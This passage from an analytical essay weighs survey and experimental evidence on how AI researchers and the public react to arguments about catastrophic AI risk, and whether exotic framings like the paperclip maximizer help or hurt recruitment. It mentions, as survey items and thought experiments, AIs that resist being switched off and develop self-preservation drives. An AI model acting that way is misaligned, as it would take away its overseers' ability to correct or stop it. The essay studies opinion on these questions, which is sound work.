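| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

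Safety researchers and other AI researchers are closest on self-preservation and much further apart on the off switch. If that is right, researchers outside the safety field mostly do not object to the strange part of the paperclip story, in which a machine resists being turned off. They doubt that it would succeed, as Pinker did. But the safety researchers' averages are based on very few people. Field's occupation percentages fit a total of 86 answers, eight of them from safety researchers, most of whom had taken part in the same fellowship programme.

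### Does ignorance cause doubt?

Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks were overstated. The correlation was −0.23, which means familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Field suggested that doubts about AI safety might come more from not knowing the literature than from disagreeing with it.

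The correlation does not show this, partly because the safety researchers are in the sample. They know the vocabulary because it is their job, and they also think the risks are serious. Even a handful of them can produce a correlation when nobody else's opinion depends on what they know. Suppose that safety researchers make up 9.3% of the sample and score two points higher than everyone else on familiarity, which Field coded from 0 to 4. They score about 1.7 points lower on the statement that risks are overstated. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread, was 1.19 for that statement, and about 1.3 would be reasonable for familiarity. The correlation due to the safety researchers alone is then

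0.093 × 0.907 × 2 × (−1.7) / (1.3 × 1.19) ≈ −0.19

The two-point gap and the 1.3 are guesses, but they show that eight or ten people could account for most of the result. Field could check this by leaving those people out.

Researchers who find the danger plausible are also likely to read more about it and learn more of the terms than those who find it silly, so their opinions could explain their knowledge rather than the reverse. The same problem affects Field's finding that 15% of those who knew "scalable oversight" well (methods for supervising AIs more capable than their supervisors) thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

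A better test is to give people something to read and see whether they change their minds, and Field tried this too. The survey software randomly assigned each respondent one of four passages:

- a summary of worries about alignment by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook
- part of Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which is mostly about other technologies
- a vivid scenario of the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"
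- a Wired article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor extinction and served as the comparison

Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned on average, but no passage had a statistically significant effect. They found Russell's passage the most convincing, though the differences between passages were also too small to rule out chance.

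Field took this as a sign that the two worldviews are robust, but it may only reflect the experiment's small size. Only 87 of the 111 respondents got past the readings into the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage. With groups that small, a half-point difference between the effects of two passages on the five-point scale might well go undetected. Professionals who have thought about AI for years also have little reason to change their position after a five-minute excerpt. Field chose none of the passages to test the paperclip story, so we can learn little from the result about whether that story puts researchers off.

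In written comments, one respondent dismissed a passage as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and others objected to extending a trend line into the future. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent named the idea that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". Field likewise blamed "cartoonish versions" of the concerns in public discussion, giving the Terminator as the example, but did not measure their effect.

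### Interviews before ChatGPT

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers. According to the project's page, *Interviews*, Gates picked 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, another large machine learning conference. The questions, summarized in *Interviews with 97 AI Researchers*, covered the alignment problem, "instrumental incentives" (much the same idea as instrumental convergence) and whether the researchers were interested in working on alignment.

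The invitation did not mention AI safety, so people could not easily accept or refuse because of their views on it. But Gates thought that fewer than 5% had replied, and that those who did were mostly friendly, sociable people with time to spare or a use for the money. Gates reported that most of them had not heard of AI alignment. In Field's later survey, two-thirds of respondents knew at least a little about the alignment problem. The samples are too different for a strict comparison, but awareness very likely grew in between, given how much ChatGPT did to publicise the idea.

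Researchers who are interviewed hear the argument before judging it, which avoids testing them on vocabulary. Field used 42 of the transcripts to write the survey, with the language model Claude extracting the main objections. The nine resulting statements are about how far away AGI is, whether people could control it, and what deserves priority. None of them is a complaint that the examples are silly, which is some evidence that exotic framing was not the main objection, though interviewees may have been too polite to complain to someone who had just explained the danger to them. Since 83 researchers agreed to share anonymised transcripts, anyone could search them for mentions of paperclips and Terminators and see who brought them up first.

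Gates also followed up on which AI safety readings researchers preferred. According to Field's summary, they liked technical pieces written by machine learning researchers for their colleagues more than philosophical ones. This fits Garfinkel's complaint that the classic arguments contain little about how AI development works. However, the result shows what researchers liked in 2022, which may differ from what persuaded them.

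### Engineers and philosophers

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, had described a similar division shortly before Gates began the interviews. In *More Is Different for AI*, he contrasted two ways of thinking about the risks. The engineering approach is to start from problems that existing systems have and ask which will get worse. The philosophy approach is to start from the limit of very advanced systems and allow thought experiments that would be implausible for present ones. Steinhardt's example of such a thought experiment was Bostrom's paperclip maximizer.

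In Steinhardt's experience, committed engineers consider the philosophers "fundamentally confused and ungrounded", while committed philosophers think most engineering work misses what matters for long-term safety. He wanted people to use both approaches. He argued that AI systems can change in kind as they grow, so the problems of today's systems are an incomplete guide to future problems. A reader pointed out that all his evidence for such changes came from the engineers' side. He replied that he didn't think engineering was inferior, but that machine learning researchers relied on it for about 95% of their predictions and he would prefer something closer to half.

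On this view, replacing the paperclips with a more serious example would not help much. An engineer would object just as strongly to a sober essay about a superintelligence running a power grid, because nobody can run an experiment on a superintelligence. Field's respondents who disliked extending trend lines were making that sort of objection to material that was not about paperclips.

Researchers also have a historical reason for caution. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic AI researcher recalls a 2017 meeting at Asilomar, California, where the academics were averse to speculating about the future. The researcher attributes this to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation because earlier researchers had promised too much. Academics who had learned to distrust grand predictions of AI's success might well have the same reaction to claims that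 it would kill everyone. The researcher writes that academics are still a bit more cautious in late 2026, but that AI can already do so much that not much speculation is needed.

### Large surveys on extinction

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, an organisation concerned with existential risk. In October 2023 it invited about 20,000 authors from six leading conferences and journals to take a survey, and 2,778 did. The survey's most quoted question was about the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% across 1,321 answers. The mean was higher because a minority gave much higher numbers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that, depending on the question, between 38% and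 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

Self-selection can badly distort such figures. When the organisers of the public event at Harvard asked their audience a slightly altered version of the question beforehand, the median answer was in the 40–60% range. Critics suspect that self-selection also affected the AI Impacts survey, though less severely. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he had read the questions and declined to answer because many took an "AI-doomer" perspective.

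Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied to such criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation did not mention risk, and about 95% of people who answered one question finished the survey. A small informal poll suggested that perhaps 10% of non-respondents, or about 1,700 people, had not taken part because of their opinions. If all of them would have answered zero, and the other non-respondents resemble the participants, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the published answers, which Grace says is still 5%. The poll is weak evidence, but refusals like Dietterich's would have to be much more common to change the result.

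*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed a later and larger survey, which 4,260 researchers answered in June and July 2024. When researchers were asked to name the one thing about AI that most worried them, the most common answer was malicious use, at 11%. Another 5% named hype, 4% named alignment and control, and only about 3% named existential risk. These results are compatible with those of the first survey, which measured how likely researchers think a catastrophe is, not what worries them most. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about disinformation, which is already here.

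The 2024 survey also had a low response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but the answers they analysed came from about 4% of those invited. They criticise the AI Impacts question for treating researchers as forecasters and obscuring their uncertainty. This is fair, though their own question let each respondent name only one worry, so any others went unrecorded.

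The published quotations from respondents suggest what some researchers imagine when they hear about existential risk. One respondent was not worried about rogue superintelligence "like in a HAL9000-like or SkyNet-like scenario", and another complained that people see AI as evil, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". None of the published quotations mentions paperclips. A few quotations can't establish what most researchers picture, but films may have done more than Bostrom's thought experiments to make the danger seem fictional.

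### Whether concern rose with the coverage

AI Impacts ran its survey in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT and the open letters. The median risk estimate was at least 5% both times, as in 2016, and Grace describes no marked change, even though coverage of the subject grew enormously between the two surveys. However, people tend to answer in round numbers, and many could have changed their minds without moving the median.

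AI Impacts ran another wave of its survey in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace wrote that the results were coming soon. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) asked 241 language models the same question, but still compared their answers with those human experts gave in 2023. The newest large survey with a published estimate of extinction risk therefore appears to be three years old.

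Other signs suggest that concern has risen. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a new survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development. This is only indirect evidence of worry about extinction, since people can also want a slowdown because of jobs or cyberattacks. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for tools to control the pace of automated AI research. They warn, without using a thought experiment, that capabilities might outrun our ability to understand or control AI. The signatures show that many insiders are worried, but not what share of them.

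### Framing, unfamiliarity or disagreement

Unfamiliarity with the arguments is the easiest to document of the three usual explanations for researchers' doubts, but it explains less than Field hoped. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" gave a median risk estimate of 5%, the same as the whole group. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of doubt, their estimate should have been lower.

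The evidence for real disagreement is better, particularly about how soon very capable AI will arrive. In the 2024 survey, about 5% of researchers who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Only 2% of the first group named hype, compared with 10% of the second. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of Dietterich's association, 76% of whom thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Such doubts should weaken as AI improves, regardless of the stories people tell about it, and the signs of growing concern in 2026 are consistent with that.

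The evidence that exotic framing caused the doubts is the weakest, mostly impressions like Garfinkel's and a few remarks about films. But surveys like these would probably miss much of the framing's effect. A researcher who laughed at the paperclip thought experiment ten years ago and never read further would be counted in Field's survey only as someone unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence." Finding such people would require asking respondents what they had first heard about AI risk and why they stopped reading.

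## Evidence on recruitment

Nearly all the evidence on recruitment comes from people who joined the field. Someone who liked the paperclip story and took up AI safety research is much easier to find and interview than someone who laughed and did something else. The first question is therefore what people who joined can and can't tell us about recruitment.

### Who a survey of members misses

In an invented example, a thousand machine learning students hear the paperclip story. Twenty of them join the field, but the story puts off another 60 who would have joined after a plain account of the same argument. A few years later, a survey of the field's members includes the 20, who all say they came in through the story, and misses the 60, so the story looks like an excellent recruiting tool.

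How many people the field lost because of the story depends on how many of the 20 would also have joined after the plain account. The plain account would have brought in 60 people if none of them would have joined and 80 if all of them would have, so the story lost the field between 40 and 60 people.

Now suppose the story put off only 5 people instead of 60. The survey of members would give the same result, but the story would probably have helped. It brought in 20 people, and the plain account would have done better only if more than 15 of them would have joined anyway. A careful interviewer could ask the 20 about that, but those members know nothing about the people who stayed away.

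The story could also recruit as many people as the plain account if it reached a larger audience. At 20 recruits per thousand listeners, against 60 to 80 for the plain account, it would need three to four times as many listeners, which doesn't seem impossible for a story that people enjoy repeating.

An experiment could detect effects this large fairly easily. If 500 students heard each version, about 10 would join after the story and 30 to 40 after the plain account, a gap that chance would rarely produce. But students take years to choose a career, so someone would have to keep track of them for that long.

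### Books, friends and Harry Potter

The most detailed survey of how people enter AI safety and related fields comes from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded a lot of AI safety research. In late 2020, its staff surveyed about 200 people who were doing or considering longtermist work, which includes AI safety research but is broader (Rose, *Introduction & Takeaways*). The survey was by invitation, mostly to people the staff or their advisers expected to do unusual amounts of good.

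Respondents rated 34 organisations, authors and meeting places by how much each had helped or hindered them in having a positive impact. The works of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, the two men most associated with the paperclip story, ranked near the top on several measures, alongside organisations such as 80,000 Hours. However, organisations received 60–70% of the total credit and written works only 20–30%. On one measure that also counted direct contact with particular people, such as conversations, those people received about 30% and written works about 15%.

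"Nick Bostrom's works" is a very broad item, and someone who rated it highly may have liked the paperclip thought experiment or may have valued the rest of *Superintelligence* despite it. The question was also about impact on the respondent's life, not about what convinced them that AI is dangerous.

The respondents also described how they first came across effective altruism or related ideas. Open Philanthropy found that another person played some part in 79 of the 217 cases (36%). School or university classes, nearly all in philosophy, introduced 4% of respondents. Rose was surprised that this was more than Bostrom's work introduced, but the numbers are so small that the order could easily be chance. Some respondents arrived through the Wait But Why post that contains the story of Turry, and others through the same blog's post about choosing a career. Together, the two sets of answers suggest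 that Bostrom mostly influenced people who had already found the subject some other way.

Larger surveys of the surrounding movements have asked more simply where people came from.

| Who answered | Question | Most common answers |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong users, 2023 (558 took part) | How did you find LessWrong? | *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* 28.5%; a link on Slate Star Codex or its successor 16.3%; a friend 11.1% |
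| LessWrong users, 2024 (279 took part) | The same | *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* 21.9%; a link on Slate Star Codex or its successor 17.3%; a friend 12.7% |
| Effective altruists, 2024 | Where did you first hear of effective altruism? | Personal contact 17.9%; 80,000 Hours 15.8%; a book, article or blog post 12.7% |

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* is a very long fan fiction by Yudkowsky in which Harry approaches magic as a scientist would. It is an odd way to recruit people, but it is not about AI. Only five people in the 2023 survey said they had found LessWrong through favourable news coverage.

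The share of effective altruists who first heard of the movement on LessWrong fell from 39% in 2014 to below 10% in 2024. Of the 220 people in the 2024 survey who gave details of the book, article or blog post that had introduced them to it, about 35% named the philosopher Peter Singer, who writes mostly about poverty and animals. About eight people named Yudkowsky, the probable inventor of the paperclip story, and about seven named Steven Pinker, its best-known critic.

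People also arrive through podcasts, about half of them through Sam Harris's. Harris interviewed Yudkowsky about paperclips in 2018. But according to Open Philanthropy, the big rise in people arriving through podcasts came in 2020, the year Harris interviewed the philosopher William MacAskill and publicly pledged to give to charity.

None of these is a survey of AI safety researchers. Many effective altruists work on global poverty, and only about 15% of the LessWrong users in either year worked or studied in AI of any kind. But the results do suggest that the routes attract different people. In the 2024 survey of effective altruists, about 8% of men had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, compared with 4% of women. Women were much more likely than men to have heard of it from somebody they knew. A field that relied on its forums and the stories popular there might recruit enough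 people and still miss whole groups.

Training programmes are closer to the field. One of the largest is MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. MATS (2026) analysed responses from 123 former participants to a 2025 survey. Asked how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, and 24 professional connections. These benefits all came after the participants had decided to apply, and the survey results do not cover what first interested them in AI safety.

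MATS may already have better evidence in its applications. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in the summer of 2026, and all of them had to describe their motivation. A researcher could count how many of those statements mention a book, a course, a colleague, a technical paper or the paperclip maximizer thought experiment. Applicants will write what they think the selectors want to hear, but most of them were not accepted, so the sample would at least not be limited to people who succeeded in the field.

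### People who were put off

Rose acknowledged that the Open Philanthropy survey was mainly about "success stories". The sample would not have included people who were entirely put off by the movement, though it might have included people who were partly put off.

Some people do seem to have been put off, even among the respondents, who had stayed involved. Organisations, writings and meeting places associated with rationalist ideas tended to get negative responses more often than other influences, with more respondents disliking them and more saying they had been hindered by them. Some of these items still had a high positive score overall, so they seem to have helped many people while annoying others. This is the best numerical evidence that the rationalist community's style has drawbacks.

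The survey does not show whether these respondents disliked the basilisk or something else, such as a bad workshop or an unpleasant argument online. Open Philanthropy encouraged respondents to be critical, even on the basis of gut feelings. But it could see who wrote each response, and people who hope for grants from a foundation may be careful about criticising others it funds.

*Superintelligence* drew Ben Garfinkel in, but the field's silly examples made him uncomfortable. The same book might have put off a less patient reader. His "bounce off" remark is weaker evidence about recruitment because it describes other people, and we don't know whether any of them would otherwise have changed careers.

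First-hand testimony would be valuable here, but counting it would be misleading, because people who joined the field are more likely to tell their stories than people who were put off. Converts have colleagues who enjoy hearing how they were converted, and podcast hosts sometimes ask them about it. Someone who decided at twenty that AI safety was science fiction and became a database engineer has probably forgotten about it. Advice for newcomers has the same bias. *How to become an AI safety researcher* draws on interviews with people who made it into the field, all of whom had studied a STEM subject, and warns readers about survivorship bias.

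Some relevant data are not public. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, organizers of research events called Alignment Jams mentioned an in-depth survey of 70 people about arguments for AI risk, "basically, 'what converted you'", and offered to share the results privately. Such a survey could show whether thought experiments persuade people more often than technical papers do, but the word "converted" suggests that it would miss people who were not persuaded.

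Vael Gates's interviews included outsiders. *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews* explains that Gates asked the researchers why they were or were not interested in working on alignment. Surveys of members can't show why other people aren't interested. However, the interviewees heard a fairly plain version of the argument, and nobody has run the same study with a version built on exotic thought experiments.

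### Do doomsday arguments help the labs to hire?

In September 2026 Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade made nearly the opposite complaint. He is a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council. Ortutay and Chan quoted him as saying that doomsday arguments were "sci-fi" and appealed to "a certain childish style of thinking". He thought the leading AI labs found them tempting because "it helps them recruit certain types of folks".

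If he is right, the arguments attract talent rather than driving it away, though they might still put off the wider public. But he was talking about companies that build AI, not safety research in general, and his claim covered doomsday arguments of every sort.

His remark is an impression, and he named no recruit it applied to. To test it, a lab could ask new employees how seriously they had taken the risk of extinction before they applied, and whether it affected their choice of employer. Better still, it could advertise the same job at the same pay in two versions, only one of which mentioned catastrophic risk, and compare who applied. Outsiders could examine recruiters' messages to candidates.

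The public evidence fits the claim only loosely. MATS says that more than 200 of its former participants work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, and various research institutes and other organisations, so people who train to make AI safer do often join the labs. They might join because they fear a catastrophe, but the labs also offer high salaries and access to the most capable models. The same fear can also lead staff to leave, as it did when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Hiring data cannot show whether the thinking is childish.

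### A field that grew anyway

The strongest version of the complaint is that exotic stories crippled recruitment. If that were true, the field should have stayed small or shrunk.

It has grown quickly instead. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates its size in full-time equivalents, which count two half-time workers as one.

| | 2022 | 2025 | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 | 26% |
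| Policy, advocacy and other work | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

The figures are rough because the analyst searched for organisations with the help of an AI tool and estimated their staff numbers from their websites. A commenter objected that this misses researchers who work on safety at universities or elsewhere without using the label. Other errors inflate the total. An employee of one listed institute thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 people should be counted, and Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. Some of the apparent growth also comes from better counting. The analyst's curve for the newer data on technical staff rises by 21% a year, which implies about 350 of them in 2022 rather than 300. But even with any plausible correction, the figures would still show that the field could recruit.

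The growth still doesn't show that the stories were harmless. In the invented example the field gains 20 people, and anyone who looked only at its size would think recruitment was going well. The real field might have reached 2,000 people by 2025 with better examples.

The timing of the field's growth is also weak evidence that thought experiments such as the paperclip maximizer put recruits off. The number of technical researchers rose slowly from 2010 to 2020, when Bostrom and Yudkowsky were the field's most prominent voices, and much faster afterwards. The thought experiments may have slowed recruitment, but in 2012 there was also little money for such work, hardly anywhere to do it, and no AI system that looked capable of hurting anybody.

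All of that changed, and the changes probably matter more than the stories in either direction. ChatGPT cannot have started the rise in technical research, which began around 2020, more than two years before its release. Foundation funding and new jobs at AI companies are more likely causes. Anthropic, founded in 2021, accounts for 40 of the technical researchers on the list. Policy work grew sharply around 2023, which fits the timing of ChatGPT and the open letters much better. Governments also began to hire. The British and American AI institutes and the European AI Office, none of which existed before 2023, account for about 135 people on the two lists. No one seems to have worked out how much each cause contributed.

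The kind of work has changed too. "Agent foundations", the mathematical study of idealised agents, is the research closest in spirit to a paperclip maximizer. The list has eight people in that category, not counting MIRI's former research team. Hundreds of others test language models, try to make them safer or study what happens inside them. The stories may have put people off the more philosophical research, or researchers may prefer to study existing systems.

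The field now has more junior applicants than it can take. MATS had about 18 applicants for every place in 2026. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, but was criticizing how little the companies invested in such jobs, not describing a shortage of people who wanted them.

Experienced researchers who could supervise the newcomers are much scarcer. If the stories did lasting damage to recruitment, it was likely among this group. A professor in 2014 had a reputation to protect and few respectable colleagues in the field, and so had more reason than a student has today to avoid a field associated with the paperclip thought experiment. Some of the professors who stayed away might otherwise be mentors now, but this is a guess.

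## Experiments and polls on the public

Very few people who hear that AI could kill everyone will consider a career in preventing it. The rest can worry, vote, sign a petition or soon forget about it. Researchers have studied these reactions mostly by giving people something to read and measuring what changes. People who hate the text remain in the sample, which avoids the main problem with surveys of the field's members.

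Nearly all of these studies test the claim that AI could cause human extinction, or arguments for it, and none tests the paperclip maximizer or Roko's basilisk. They are still useful because they show how people react to the claim without the exotic thought experiments. If people respond badly even then, the thought experiments can't be the only cause.

### Short arguments and a piece about music

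AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of the American public in 2024, with about 570 participants in total and 500 in the largest. Each participant first estimated p(doom), defined as the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered. Participants then read one short argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated p(doom) again.

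In the first poll, each argument came with counterarguments. One argument, as it appears in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, is that humans dominate other species because of their superior abilities, so an AI with superior abilities would dominate humans. A counterargument is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not clearly dominated them. After reading both sides, 21 people lowered their p(doom), 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. If people were equally likely to move either way, a split at least that lopsided would happen about one time in eighty.

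The pollsters then removed the counterarguments. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rose by about 1.3 points. This effect is very small and may not be real, since 100 people moved up and 75 moved down, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in fifteen.

Nobody randomly assigned people to read the counterarguments, so the polls are only rough evidence that counterarguments reverse the effect. If they do, the reversal matters for press coverage, because news articles about extinction usually quote a sceptic. One reader suggested following each counterargument with a reply to see whether the effect would reverse again.

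The pollsters also included a control. They introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It ranked third from the bottom at raising p(doom), as one would hope, but third from the top for how compelling people found it. People may have been rating how reasonable the text sounded, and the claim about music is reasonable. Either way, we should be wary of any study that relies on people saying how convincing a message is.

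The arguments that raised p(doom) most were about human processes getting out of hand:

- AI gives some people much more power, and they choose a future that others would find catastrophic.
- AI speeds up the development of other dangerous technologies and puts them in more hands.
- Events move so fast that people no longer have time to make real choices.

Arguments about AIs as powerful new agents did less well. One is that people will build highly competent AIs whose goals are incompatible with human welfare, and that the AIs will achieve those goals. The paperclip story illustrates this argument, but the poll's version didn't mention paperclips. This is some evidence that the public finds the underlying idea less persuasive than other reasons for worrying about AI, however it is presented.

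This is weak evidence, because the 500 readers were split among eleven arguments, or about 45 each. At the average rates, nine of those 45 would raise their estimate and seven would lower it, so two or three people could move an argument several places up or down the list.

The argument from expert opinion did worst, possibly because of the number it used, as a reader of the results pointed out. The text gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction, while participants' own estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. Someone who had said 20% would sensibly lower their estimate after learning that experts say 5%. The one-sentence statement of 2023 also relied almost entirely on who had signed it, but it contained no number, so it would not have had this effect.

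The estimates were also not very reliable. People gave substantially lower figures when they chose from buttons showing ranges than when they typed a number or moved a slider, perhaps because a button marked "<1%" made a low answer seem acceptable. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5, yet cut their p(doom) from 26% to zero.

### An evening at Harvard

A longer and more personal presentation seems to change people's views more. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, answered questions and counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35, and then took questions from the audience. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose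 from 50% to 70% among the 89 people who answered surveys both before and after the event.

The median estimate rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, a move of only one range among the seven that people could choose from. The average rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer as before, so most people at the talk did not change their estimate, as in the AI Impacts poll.

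Those who knew least about the subject moved most. (The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it.)

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

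These newcomers had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and before the talk their estimates were already about as high as everyone else's. They may have come half convinced, so their response is weak evidence that newcomers in general are easy to persuade. People who had followed the subject for years had presumably made up their minds already, so a talk was less likely to change them.

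The study also lacked a comparison group that heard a different talk. Listeners may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker, although the surveys were anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left early because they disliked what they heard. Soares co-wrote the paper about his own talk.

Even so, the counterarguments did not make people less convinced at Harvard, although they apparently did in the first AI Impacts poll. This is possibly because Soares could reply to them at Harvard. The audience was so unusual that the reason may be different, but the result fits the suggestion that an objection is less persuasive when someone answers it.

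### Frightening articles

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, recruited a more ordinary group of readers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They mainly asked whether it matters if a text describes AI in human terms, such as by saying that language models "think" and "make decisions". They gave 718 people matching texts with and without such language and found little or no difference in what readers believed afterwards.

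To check that reading could change anyone's mind in one session, the researchers gave another 97 people a "Doomsday" packet. It contained excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI, including a warning that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons.

Hou and colleagues reported the results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 means that the data are ten times as probable if the text had an effect as if it had none. After reading the Doomsday packet, people thought worse of AI's overall impact on society (Bayes factor about 147,000) and had less faith in safety testing (about 37). But there was no clear change in whether they thought humans might lose control of AI, and they did not become more inclined to think that AI would replace human workers.

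So the packet made people gloomier about AI but did not clearly persuade them of what AI safety researchers worry about most. The sample of 97 people may have been too small to show that effect. The questions on loss of control and safety testing also differed before and after the reading, and their order was fixed, so the change in questions could explain part of the drop in confidence about testing. The question on society was the same both times, so that result is more reliable. Still, everyone read the same packet, and the analysis compared their answers only with their own earlier ones.

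Together, the results for human-like language and the Doomsday packet suggest that content matters more than vocabulary. This may not extend to the paperclip example, even when the argument is the same, because calling a model a "thinker" is a much smaller change than asking someone to imagine the solar system turned into paperclips.

### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics think talk of extinction draws concern away from proximate harms, meaning harms from AI that are happening now or expected soon, such as bias, misinformation and job loss. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments on the subject. The three experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants from Prolific: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and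 4,800 Americans in the third.

Participants in the main groups saw five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group saw headlines about existential threats from AI, another about its immediate risks, and a third about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results.

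Afterwards, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average rating. The adjusted *P* value corrects for testing 69 hypotheses, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *P* |
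|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
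| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If existential headlines distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. Six of the seven changes in those ratings were positive, though most were too small to distinguish from zero. The seventh was a drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A critic could reasonably cite that drop, but it disappeared in the third experiment, which had a larger sample and which Hoes and Gilardi ran partly to check their earlier results.

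People in every group, including those shown a few alarming headlines, thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

This is good evidence against one version of the distraction argument, in which readers who learn about extinction stop caring about bias. It is much weaker evidence against Calo's version, which was about limited money and political attention, because participants could rate every danger highly without having to choose among them as legislators with limited time do. The experiments also measured opinions just after people had read five headlines, and years of such headlines might have a different effect, in either direction.

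### What would make people act

Someone can believe that AI might end humanity and do nothing about it. The Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for AI regulation, therefore tested which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which 1,063 Americans took on 20 and 21 October 2025.

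The 18 messages covered jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk, with three on each theme. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages picked at random, and the person chose the most and least compelling. This method suited the purpose better than rating scales, since people tend to give high marks to everything.

The number of times each message appeared was therefore about

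1,063 people × 15 questions × 4 messages / 18 ≈ 3,540

A simple way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people chose it as worst from the number of times they chose it as best, then divide by the number of times it appeared. If people chose at random, each message would be chosen as best about 885 times and as worst about 885 times, and would score about zero. A message that appeared 3,540 times and was chosen as best 1,100 times and as worst 700 times would score 400 / 3,540, or about +0.11. Scores range from −1, for a message always chosen as worst, to +1, for one always chosen as best.

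Jobs ranked first and children second. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

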